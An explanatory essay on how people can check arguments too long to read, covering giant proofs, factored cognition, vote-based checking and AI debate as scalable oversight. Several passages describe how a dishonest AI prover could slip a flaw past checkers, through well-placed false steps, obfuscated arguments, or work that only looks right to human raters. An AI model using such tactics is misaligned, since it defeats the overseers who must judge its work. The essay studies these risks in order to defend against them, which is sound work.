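# How to check an argument too long for anyone to read

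## Why some arguments cannot be read by the people who must judge them

People often have to decide whether to accept a conclusion when the argument for it is too long for them to read or takes years of training to follow. Mathematicians have faced this problem for decades with a few proofs too long for any one person to work through. The problem has spread now that AI systems write proofs, programs and research reports in days, while the people who must approve the work have no more time to read than before. They can use several substitutes for a full reading, but each misses a different kind of error.

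The sizes vary enormously. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries, has a proof of well over 10,000 journal pages. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, answered a question about colouring whole numbers with a computer-made proof of almost 200 terabytes. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced a result in mathematical physics with a written proof of 1,147 pages, and Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* puts the accompanying computer code at around a million lines. A month later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. It consists of roughly 17 million lines of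 Lean, a formal language with software that checks every step. That is probably more Lean than human beings have ever written, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. (A figure of 250,000 pages also went round. Alpöge has since said that it was a joke, as Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports.)

At one page an hour, which is quick for checking research mathematics, and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need five years to check 10,000 pages, and would have to know the field already. Someone reading a megabyte of plain text a day, about the most anyone can read while doing little else, would need 200 million days, or some 550,000 years, to read the 200 terabytes. The 1,147 pages would take only seven months at a page an hour. A determined specialist could manage that, but length is not the only obstacle. Mint reports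 that the five physicists who examined the result said they "do not claim to fully understand" the long proof.

### An argument of 1,000 steps

The *claim* is the conclusion that someone must decide whether to accept. A *step* is the smallest part of an argument that one person can judge alone, so the number of steps depends partly on who is reading. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, cite Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres. The proof takes a few hundred printed pages when written for mathematicians and hundreds of millions of elementary inferences when written for a machine. The *prover*, a person or an AI system, supplies the argument. Nobody needs to trust the prover. The *checker*, a person or a machine, examines all or part of the argument.

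A checking procedure can fail by accepting a false claim or by rejecting a true one. It has *soundness* if the checker accepts a false claim only with a small, stated probability ε, whatever the prover does. It has *completeness* if the checker accepts a true claim, honestly argued, with high probability, say 1 − δ. A checker can trivially achieve perfect soundness alone by rejecting every claim, or perfect completeness alone by accepting every claim.

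Soundness is also a weaker guarantee than it may seem, because the chance that an accepted claim is false can be much higher than ε. Suppose that ε is 5 per cent, only one claim in a hundred is true, and the checker accepts every true claim. Out of 10,000 claims, the checker then accepts the 100 true ones and about 495 false ones, so roughly one accepted claim in six is true. This matters a good deal when provers can produce thousands of arguments.

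Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and every step must be right for the argument to hold. If each step is right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, then all of them are right with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Exactly one step is wrong in another 37 per cent of cases, and two or more are wrong in the remaining 26 per cent. If each step is right with probability 0.99, the chance that all of them are right drops to about 1 in 23,000. To be 99 per cent sure that every step is right, we need an error rate of about 1 in 100,000 per step.

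This calculation assumes that errors are independent. If they share a cause, they cluster, so the average is still one false step per argument, but more arguments have no errors and the flawed ones have several. In the extreme case, where the steps are either all true or all false, the whole argument is as reliable as any single step. Not all arguments are chains, either. A historian with five separate pieces of evidence for a date can lose one and keep the conclusion. And a false step that defeats an argument doesn't make its conclusion false, since a better argument may exist. The 1,000-step chain is therefore a hard case, chosen because it shows clearly what each method of checking can and cannot catch.

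Reading the whole argument does not guarantee that it is correct either. Suppose a reader checks all 1,000 steps, notices a false one nine times in ten, and never flags a correct one. If this reader finds nothing wrong, the probability that every step is right rises from 0.37 to about 0.90. It is fairer to hold a shortcut to that standard than to certainty. The calculation assumes that errors are accidental, but a dishonest prover needs only one false step and will put it where the reader is least likely to notice.

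### When checking is easier than producing

Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes some trial and error, while confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the filled-in grid in a minute or two by going through its rows, columns and boxes. If all work were this much easier to check than to do, long arguments would be much less of a problem, because a weak checker could check a strong prover's work.

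A small change to a problem can remove the easy way to check its answer. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Heule and colleagues proved that the numbers from 1 to n can be coloured with two colours so that no triple is all one colour when n = 7,824, but not when n = 7,825. The first result has a short certificate, a list of 7,824 colours that a computer can check in a second. The second is a claim about all 2⁷⁸²⁵ possible colourings, so no single colouring can prove it.

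The team treated each number as a true-or-false variable and each triple as a constraint that its three variables must not all have the same value. They split the problem into a million cases and used a SAT solver, a program that looks for assignments satisfying a list of logical constraints, to rule out every case and record why. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced the 200-terabyte proof. The team also published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can rebuild the proof.

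Checking that record took about five times as much processor time as producing it. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes an independent run that took 508 days of processor time to produce the proof again, 871 to convert it to a more detailed format, and 2,608 to check it. The checking program is simple and has a formal proof of its own correctness, so people can trust it instead of a highly tuned solver. The result still depends on whether the logical formula correctly expresses the question about triples. A person can judge that by reading, because the translation follows a single short rule.

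Still, it is reasonable to think that checking work is generally easier than producing it. Referees spend days on papers that took a year to write. People can tell that a roof leaks without knowing how to build one. In complexity theory, NP is the class of problems whose answers a computer can verify quickly, and most specialists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly.

But in these examples someone can state the test in advance and apply it now. There is no such test for advice to change careers, a plan for merging two hospitals, or a judgement that one line of research is more promising than another. The outcome arrives years later, and even then nobody sees what the alternative would have brought. A person who wants to check the advice today has to estimate the outcome afresh, which is the work the adviser was supposed to do. A referee may also finish a report quickly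 only because they missed errors. If the prover is untrustworthy, checking gets harder, because the prover can choose the bad answer with the least visible faults.

So there is probably no general law about how hard it is to check a claim. Checking tends to be easy when the claim is that a particular thing works and somebody has written down what working means. It tends to be hard when the claim is that no such thing exists, or that nothing better does. For example, a single failing input proves that a program has a bug, but no single input can prove that it has none. The claim that a 1,000-step argument contains no false step is similarly hard to check, but anyone who finds a false step can easily refute it. Several methods for judging long arguments make use of this.

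### Is a proof that nobody can survey still a proof?

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to 1,936 configurations, as Yu and Jia recount, and used thousands of hours of computer time to check them. Three years later the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that this was not a proof in the traditional sense. He held that a proof convinces a rational person, that mathematicians can survey it, and that it can be formalised because its steps rest on logic alone. Appel and Haken's work could not be surveyed, he said, and it relied on the result of a well-designed computer experiment in place of part of the deduction. He argued that anyone who accepts the theorem on those terms has changed the meaning of "theorem" and "proof".

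Tymoczko imagined a supercomputer that reports that ordinary arithmetic is inconsistent, with a proof too long and complex for any mathematician to follow except in outline. He asked whether anyone would believe it. The four-colour theorem was easier to accept partly because it was not a shock. Something closer to this imagined case has now happened. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, lists a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis among the results that OpenAI announced in October 2026. The hypothesis is a conjectured limit on the speed of algorithms, and researchers had long assumed it to be true.

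The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability comes in degrees and depends on the reader. Students fail to follow plenty of proofs that are still accepted, so a proof shouldn't be rejected because professionals struggle with it. Others pointed out that splitting a problem into cases is an old and accepted method, and that Appel and Haken just had more cases than usual. The reply that has mattered most in practice came from people who build proof-checking software. They write the doubtful part of a proof in a strict formal language and check it with a program small enough to read. The four-colour theorem has since passed such a check.

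This means people survey the checker instead of the proof, but belief in the result still rests partly on a machine having run correctly, as Tymoczko argued. That seems less damaging than he thought, because a human reading is also a physical process with a failure rate, as the nine-times-in-ten reader above illustrates. A practical worry remains, which his critics mostly share, that errors are less likely to be found in a text few people can survey.

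Yu and Jia propose a weaker form of his demand. Every proof should have at least one reduced version that a given checker has the resources to verify, and that differs from the original by no more than the checker has agreed to accept. They acknowledge that there is no standard measure of how much meaning a reduced version loses, and that some proofs may have no version that is both short enough and faithful enough.

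### True, correct, understood

Much of the dispute over surveyability is easier to follow if we ask what the reader wants. A reader may want to know that the claim is true. They may also want to know that this particular argument for it is right, which is different because people often give bad arguments for true claims. Or they may want to understand why the claim is true and be able to use the idea elsewhere.

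When OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen still thinks the code reflects a genuine solution, according to Hindustan Times. In that case the claim is probably true, but the code does not support the argument printed in the paper, although it seemed to.

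Mathematicians do not yet understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations from the Lean community, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, ran its 17 million lines through several independent checkers and certified both the statement and the proof. Alpöge conceded that he was not yet expert in the parts that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". James Maynard of Oxford put the chance that the proof was correct at 98 or 99 per cent, but for him the aim had always been the explanation. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their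 hardest problems* (2026) quotes both Calegari and Maynard.

How much this matters depends on what someone needs from the argument. An engineer who relies on a theorem needs it to be true. A referee must vouch for the written argument, and a mathematician who hopes to prove the next theorem needs to understand the idea behind the proof. Soundness, as defined above, addresses only the engineer's need, because it limits how often a checker accepts false claims but not how often it accepts bad arguments for true ones.

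### Supervising a prover stronger than the checker

AI developers face a version of this problem outside mathematics too. They train and correct their systems partly by having people judge the output, which works only as long as those people can tell good work from bad. When they can't, they approve whatever looks right to them, and training on that approval can teach a system to produce work that looks right, whether or not it is. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge unaided. In the terms above, a checker with little time and less ability than the prover wants soundness against that prover without rejecting most of the good work. Yu and Jia warn of the alternative, which they call symbolic oversight, in which mathematicians approve lists of machine proofs they can no longer follow. Sound checks are hard to get outside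 mathematics, and Hindustan Times points out that medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean.

Someone who cannot read the whole argument can still check it in several ways. Many people can share the reading, each taking a part small enough to judge. An opponent as able as the prover can attack the argument and point to the one step that a person should examine. The checker can read a few steps chosen at random, though these may not include a lone flaw. Software can read the whole argument if someone first translates it accurately into a formal language. The checker can read a summary or an explanation instead of the full text, but it may leave out the step that fails. Experienced readers also use heuristics, such as asking whether the same reasoning would prove something known to be false. Finally, a person can rely on others who have checked the argument, but then has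 to judge whether they are competent and honest, and whether they all made the same mistake.

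## Dividing an argument among many checkers

An argument too long for one reader can be divided among many. A thousand people who each check one step can get through the 1,000-step argument in an afternoon, and none of them needs to understand more than a page of it. But it isn't obvious how to combine their thousand verdicts into a verdict on the claim.

In *Factored Cognition*, the research non-profit Ought defines *factored cognition* as breaking a hard piece of thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks. Ought tested the idea with human participants. Factored cognition depends on *decomposition*, which means splitting a claim into sub-claims whose truth settles the claim.

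### Splitting a question until the pieces are small

In the version Ought presented in 2018, one person receives a question and can answer it, take notes, or ask sub-questions. Each sub-question goes to a different person, who can split it again. The answers go back to whoever asked for them, and that person combines them. Each person spends at most about 15 minutes and sees only their own question, the answers to their sub-questions, and any documents linked from them. To multiply 37 by 24, for example, someone could ask one person for 37 × 20 and another for 37 × 4, then add the two replies.

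In principle a tree like this can run any algorithm, but it is an open question whether people with 15 minutes each can find a good way to split the problem. Ought's example of a hard case is an exercise from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A student who reaches it has already solved many easier exercises and learned concepts along the way, but nobody in the tree has time to do that. The same difficulty affects anyone who checks expert work in pieces, because judging even a one-line step can take years of training.

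Such trees also become far too large to staff. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed *iterated amplification*, in which a machine gradually takes over most of the tree. A human expert splits a question, several copies of an AI model answer the sub-questions, and the expert combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. At first its answers are useless, so it learns only from questions that the expert can answer alone. Once it can answer those, the expert can use its help on slightly harder questions, and the model trains on those next. If all goes well, the model eventually approximates the answers that an enormous team of copies of the expert would give.

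Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest route between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It also needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. However, a hand-written program split the questions in place of the human expert, and the researchers acknowledge that the experiments therefore give no evidence on whether people can decompose real problems. Training also discards the tree of sub-questions, and the finished model may reach its answer by a completely different route, so a checker has no record of the steps to inspect.

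### One judge, one step

Ought (2019), which had more than 60 participants, switched from having people build answers in pieces to having them evaluate an expert's finished argument in pieces. Evaluating is much closer to checking a long argument.

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes an experiment in which an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false. In either case, the expert then argued for the claim, using sub-claims and short quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations that undermined the argument. The judges had not read the review, and each saw only one step of the argument. Some saw the main claim with its sub-claims and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the sub-claims were true. Others saw one sub-claim with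 the quotations for and against it. The main claim passed only if every step passed.

Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. The arguments averaged 4.2 steps, with seven or eight judgements per step. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. The step-by-step procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones under the most favourable rule for combining the judgements.

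That looks like good soundness in exchange for poor completeness, but Ought chose the rule after seeing the data, and the rule is extreme. In effect, a single judge who gave any step less than a 23 per cent chance could make the whole argument fail. Under a more ordinary rule, requiring roughly three-quarters of the judges to think each step more likely than not, nine false claims passed and 12 true ones failed. Judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read, with most average ratings above 50 per cent even for false claims. A simpler version, with quotations but no sub-claims, did about as well, so there is no sign that the extra level of decomposition helped.

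The experiment was exploratory, and some of its faults are fixable. The second expert could object only by quoting the review, and several of the claims turned out to be ambiguous. But other conditions favored the method. Ought's staff wrote the claims and were told to pick ones that suited it, and the source was a single page. Even so, the combined verdict was unreliable after four steps, which is not encouraging.

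### Misses and false alarms over 1,000 steps

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) explain in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that every extra check is another chance to catch a false claim, but also another chance to reject a true one by mistake. Smaller checks are easier, but a checker with a fixed amount of effort can put less into each one.

Suppose readers miss a false step 20 per cent of the time and object to 2 per cent of sound steps. Such readers would probably be much better than Ought's judges. With one reader per step, they will still raise about 20 objections to a correct 1,000-step argument, and the chance that they raise none is about two in a billion. If one objection is enough to reject the claim, this procedure will reject almost every argument of that length, including the correct ones.

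Suppose three independent readers check each step and the majority decides. The majority is wrong only if at least two readers make the same mistake, so the false-alarm rate falls from 2 per cent to about 0.12 per cent, or an average of 1.2 false alarms per correct argument. The chance of missing a lone false step falls from 20 per cent to about 10 per cent.

| Rule for objecting to a step | Readings needed | False alarms on a correct argument | Chance that a correct argument raises none | Chance of missing one false step |
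|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only reader objects | 1,000 | 20 | about 2 in a billion | 20% |
| At least two of three object | 3,000 | 1.2 | 31% | 10% |
| At least three of five object | 5,000 | 0.08 | 93% | 6% |
| Any one of three objects | 3,000 | 59 | practically zero | 0.8% |

With three readers and a majority vote, about seven in ten correct arguments still get at least one false alarm, so someone has to judge whether each objection is right. This takes less work than it sounds, because the judge looks at only a handful of steps, and each comes with a reason. In a vote the reasons don't count, so two readers who noticed nothing can outvote one who found a real mistake.

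If a judge is going to review objections anyway, it makes sense to let any single reader raise one. The readers then miss the false step less than 1 per cent of the time, but the judge has to deal with about 59 mistaken objections. To pass a correct argument nine times in ten, the judge can uphold only about one in every 560 mistaken objections. Judging that accurately takes time and expertise, and probably a reply from the prover. The objection and the reply may themselves be too long or too technical for the judge. Debate between AI systems is meant to solve this problem.

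### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used a more efficient way of voting to get a small language model to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the puzzle takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models could solve it with five or six discs but failed almost completely with more.

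Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of the model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini. Each call received the general strategy, the positions of the discs and the previous move, and returned the next move with the new positions. The system sampled answers until one had come up three more times than any other. It discarded badly formatted answers and very long ones, because about one in ten of the long answers was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand of the others. The run finished without a mistake.

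If each vote is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the right answer reaches a lead of k votes first with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

For p = 0.999 and a lead of k = 3, the chance of error is about one in a billion per move, or 0.1 per cent over the whole puzzle. With a lead of two, it would be about one in a million per move, and we would expect roughly one mistake in the puzzle. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the method scales well.

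In theory, the same rule makes checking the 1,000-step argument much more reliable. Suppose readers keep checking each step until one verdict, "sound" or "false", is three votes ahead. With the same error rates as before, they miss the false step only 1.5 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm on fewer than one correct argument in a hundred. This takes about 3,100 readings, only slightly more than a plain majority of three would need. Sound steps usually need only three votes, so the extra readings go to the disputed ones.

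But the Towers of Hanoi has properties that make it unusually easy to divide, and few arguments in prose have any of them. The positions of the discs contain everything about the past that matters for the next move, so a reader doesn't need to see the earlier moves. Somebody had already decided what counts as a step and supplied the strategy. Answers can be matched exactly, so counting votes is easy. The model's mistakes were also close to independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, it never got the same move wrong twice.

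*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) shows that voting can fail when mistakes aren't independent. It tested OpenAI's o4-mini on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n pieces change places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Pushkin and Abbé gave the model the strategy, used a separate call for each move, and accepted an answer once it led by three votes. The model finished the puzzle 76 per cent of the time with 11 pieces a side, 16 per cent with 12, and never with 13, which takes only 195 moves. It made almost no mistakes on most moves, but on a few hard ones it was wrong more than half the time, so extra votes made the wrong answer more likely to win.

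Letting the model work out eight moves ahead when its votes disagreed, and combining overlapping attempts, raised its success rate with 13 pieces to 76 per cent. So an argument can be divided into pieces that are too small as well as too large. The hard moves differed between models, which suggests that a mixed group of checkers would do better than many copies of one. Different kinds of checkers can still make correlated errors, though.

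The 20 per cent miss rate is an average over false steps, so a dishonest prover can choose one that readers miss more often. If 60 per cent of readers miss it, a vote decided by a lead of three lets it through 77 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a single reader. Voting therefore protects well against accidental errors but can make a well-chosen deception more likely to succeed.

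### Predicting the readers instead of hiring them

Even 3,000 readings per argument is too many if AI systems produce arguments by the thousand. *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?*, a draft its author has since replaced with a newer version, outlines a way to avoid most of them. An AI system would write its case as an *argument-network*, a set of linked assumptions and inferences, each small enough for a person to judge in perhaps 3 to 30 minutes. Other systems would predict how particular people would rate each step and how confident they would be. People could test these predictions by rating some of the steps. A scoring rule would turn the predicted ratings into a score for the whole network.

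To test the scoring rule, AI systems would try to build one high-scoring network for a claim and another for its opposite. If they succeed, the rule is worthless, because a prover could use it to argue for either side. The draft calls this "wiggle-room". The designers could then tighten the rule and repeat the test. They might, for example, accept only steps about which people are very confident, or give more weight to people who are hard to talk into contradictions. The test is attractive because it can reveal a bad rule without anyone knowing whether the claim is true.

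Passing the test proves much less than failing it. If the people whose ratings the systems predict share a false belief, the networks may agree and all be wrong. If those people don't realise they lack the knowledge to judge a step, even a perfect prediction of their ratings reproduces their error. The predictions also have to stay accurate for steps that a prover has designed to score well, which may look nothing like the ones people rated. And a failure to find two contradictory networks is reassuring only if the systems that looked for them were capable and searched as well as they could, which is hard to confirm when people don't yet trust those systems.

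Designers can partly answer these doubts by insisting on short scoring rules with little room for special cases. A rule that is right almost everywhere but wrong on a few chosen subjects should be more complicated than one that is right in general, so a short rule that leads to no contradictions is more likely to reflect good reasoning. This is plausible for deliberate bias, but much less so for shared human mistakes, which a simple rule can reproduce without special cases. The draft contains no experiments, and its author expected the method to need AI of roughly human ability.

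### Flaws that no single step contains

The proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to well over 10,000 pages and is one of the largest arguments ever divided among people. About 100 mathematicians wrote it, in several hundred journal articles. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein set out a 16-part programme for finishing it, and in 1983 he announced that the proof was complete. One of the parts concerned quasithin groups, which are small in a certain technical sense. Geoffrey Mason had written about 800 pages on them but had not finished or published the work. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith completed this part in 2004, with a proof of more than 1,200 pages.

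They found no new simple groups, so the theorem had been true all along, but for two decades its proof lacked a part as long as several books. Careful refereeing of every published article would not have solved this, because the fault was not in any of them. Likewise, the 1,000 readers in the running example can object to a false step in front of them, but nobody is assigned to a missing step.

One remedy for this kind of gap is to assign someone to check the list of parts and to require a finished text for each. This takes little work compared with reading the parts. But the list must also cover every case, and judging whether it does may take an expert who understands how the whole argument fits together.

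Other faults lie between the parts. An argument can be circular, with steps 300 and 900 each relying on the other. A word can change its meaning, so that "stable" means one thing in step 212 and something weaker in step 740. Two assumptions can each be reasonable but contradict each other. Checking every pair of steps for contradictions would require 499,500 comparisons. At ten minutes a pair and 2,000 working hours a year, this would take one person about 42 years.

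Uncertainty can also build up without any one step looking bad. Ought accepted a claim if its weakest step passed, so five steps that each had a 60 per cent chance of being right could all pass. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five are right is about 8 per cent. The rule for combining the steps has to multiply their probabilities or do something similar.

Bookkeeping can solve some of these problems. If every step lists the steps it depends on, a simple program can find circular reasoning. This only works if the prover lists the dependencies honestly and completely, so someone has to check the lists too. One reader can follow a single term through the entire argument while others check individual steps, and neighbouring readers' sections can overlap.

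Missing context is a harder problem. In Ought's experiment, one false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", which could describe teenagers. Anyone who read the whole review could tell that the reviewer meant immature adults, because one character was a college graduate, but the evidence was too scattered to fit in a short quotation. Missing context can also make a true claim hard to support. In another review, a paragraph made it clear that the reviewer liked the film, although no single sentence said so.

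Ought suggested using larger trees and allowing explanations as well as quotations in the rebuttals. Explanations would probably have helped with the activists, because the second expert had read the review and knew what was wrong. But when an argument is too long for any person to read, only a machine could take that expert's place.

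## Debate: an opponent points to the step to check

A machine could read all 1,000 steps and report the false one, but the person who has to decide may trust that machine no more than they trust the prover. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Training rewards each system only for winning, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The judge has to settle only the last point they disagree on.

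### From the whole argument to one step

Both systems receive a question and answer it. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information.

Irving and colleagues use the choice of a holiday as an example. One debater answers Alaska and the other answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards it, until the first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. This continues until one debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The debaters never list everything relevant to the choice. To keep the debate short, a debater who changes answers halfway through, for example to Hawaii, loses. The judge sees one path through all the possible arguments and relies on both debaters to choose the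 strongest statement at each point.

In the running example, the prover submits its 1,000 steps and the opponent names one, say step 612. The prover defends it, and the judge reads that step and the exchange about it. This takes one human reading, compared with about 3,100 under the best voting rule when many readers share the work.

The judge can still get that one step wrong. Suppose judges are as reliable as the readers described earlier, who miss a false step 20 per cent of the time and object to 2 per cent of sound ones. If the opponent always finds the false step, the judge rejects a false argument 80 per cent of the time. A correct argument can be rejected more than 2 per cent of the time, because that figure is an average over all sound steps, and a dishonest opponent will attack the one that looks worst. A correct argument will usually lose if it contains one step that most judges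 would wrongly reject. Asking several people about the disputed step takes little effort, but it doesn't help if most of them make the same mistake.

### Why a weak judge can settle very hard problems

In theory, debate also works for arguments far too long to write down. Suppose the prover claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a billion. The judge can test whether a particular number is prime, but can't test a billion of them. So the prover also has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and the judge checks that they add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and the opponent points to a wrong one. The prover then splits that half in the same way. After 30 rounds only one number is left, and the judge tests it.

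Complexity theorists treat a task as manageable if it takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. A judge limited to polynomial time can answer some questions alone. With one statement from a prover, such as a filled-in sudoku grid, the judge can settle any problem in NP. Further replies let the judge settle harder problems. If the number of replies can also grow polynomially, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

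Suppose a computation takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps and its memory fits on one page. Nobody could read the full record, but the prover can write down what the memory contained halfway through. If the final result is wrong, either that page is wrong or something went wrong after it, and the opponent says which. The debaters repeat this on the disputed half, and after 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

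More formally, the prover can win if there is an opening statement such that, for every reply, there is a further statement, and so on, after which the judge approves. Every problem in PSPACE has this form for some polynomial-time judge, so the answer is yes exactly when the prover can win.

The theorem assumes optimal play, meaning that each debater always makes the best possible statement. In the example, the prover has to know what was on the halfway page, and the opponent has to know whether it is right. Either might have to run all 2¹⁰⁰ steps to find out, which no computer could do. Irving and colleagues assume debaters with unlimited computing power and offer the result only as an analogy. Their hope for real debates depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they acknowledge that only experiments can show where this is true.

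Training also has to be able to find optimal play. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models debaters who start without knowing the judge's standard and learn it from verdicts. In some cases, two adversaries can never learn the right answers, although they would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes if they cooperated. Some problems take only d mistakes to learn from a perfect judge, but at least on the order of d × k mistakes if k of the verdicts are wrong. With d = 20 and k = 50, that is on the order of 1,000 mistakes. These are worst cases constructed for a proof, so ordinary training may do better.

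### When the opponent knows the claim is false but cannot find the flaw

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happened when people debated physics questions in front of human judges. At first, dishonest debaters got away with evasion and ambiguity. The researchers dealt with evasion by making each debater commit to a list of claims. For ambiguity, they proposed cross-examination, in which the opponent can ask a saved copy of a debater what an earlier statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument was attacked later, so it can't pick the most convenient meaning.

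They had no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, false arguments whose flaw neither the author nor an equally able opponent can find. Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number with 2,048 binary digits. A quick test proves that it has smaller prime factors, but finding them is extremely hard. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, arguing that there is no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but anyone who could reliably identify a false one, round after round, could factor the number.

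Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work on a real judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard, so nobody should expect to find the flaw even if there is one. They are more worried about the physics debates, where the false arguments looked much like honest ones.

A debater can follow their recipe for such an argument without knowing where the flaw is. The debater picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it supports the answer, and repeats this many times. By the end, the debater either is defending something true or has assumed so many false things that almost any answer would follow.

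The judge then sees a long argument that one debater says probably has no flaw and the other says must have one somewhere. Every step the judge checks will be right if the argument is honest, and nearly every step will be right even if it is obfuscated. A dishonest opponent can also make the same vague complaint about an honest argument. One honest physics argument already had around 30 claims when the debaters had expanded less than half of the tree. The widest disagreement over any bottom-level claim was between about 100 per cent and 96 per cent, but if 30 independent claims each have a 96 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 29 per cent. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

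The evidence is limited, because the examples all came from physics and the researchers hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Still, the difficulty seems likely to be general. An expert can be justifiably 90 per cent sure of something but unable to write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step, because much of the expert's confidence comes from experience. An argument written for a layperson may be so long and unnatural that the expert can't easily find a mistake in it.

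The 1,000-step argument avoids this problem if it is written out in full and one person can judge each step, because an able opponent can read it all. Barnes and Christiano make a similar point, that anyone who can check every step can skip the debate and run a model trained to imitate a human checker over the whole text. The problem arises when the 1,000 steps are claims that need arguments of their own. If each rests on 1,000 smaller claims, and each of those on 1,000 steps, there are a billion steps at the bottom, and nobody has written most of them down. An opponent who has no idea where the flaw is must guess right three times in a row, and if only one step is false, the chance of reaching it is one in a billion.

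### Writing everything out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by requiring the prover to write out the whole argument. It treats human judgement as a black box that answers one question at a time. The debaters have learned from many earlier human judgements, so they can predict most of the black box's answers, but the judge has to ask a person. The opponent reads the argument and names a step that it predicts a person would reject, and the judge asks a person about that step.

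Under these rules, an honest debater can win with little more work than solving the problem would take, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is. For example, an AI system could draft a long contract, and a person would read only a few disputed sentences.

That fixed number can be very large when people don't always give the same answer to the same question. In the version for such judgements, the prover states the probability that a person would say yes at each step. If the opponent disputes a figure, the judge estimates it by sampling. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the sample size as 192d² log 100, where d is about 150K and K measures how strongly small errors in individual judgements can change the final answer. Even with K = 1, this is about 20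 million samples. In a chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold, K can be as high as 1,000, which raises the number to about 20 trillion. The constants were chosen to make the proof work, and a practical test would presumably need far fewer samples. But a long chain could still need many, because the number grows with the square of K.

The other problem is the amount of writing. For a large piece of software, the prover would have to explain how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. This is feasible for an argument with 1,000 steps but hopeless for one with a billion, the kind debate was meant to make manageable.

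### Making the prover find the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to arguments that nobody has written out in full, but changes who has to find the flaw. The prover splits the claim into sub-claims, and the opponent, called the estimator, only gives each one a probability. The prover must then choose a sub-claim and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

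If neither debater can find the flaw, the estimator wins. In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator could assign a 50% probability to each of the statements about factors below and above X. A prover who also doesn't know the factors can't show that either probability is too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always find probabilities that the prover can't tell from the truth, with effort not much greater than the prover's.

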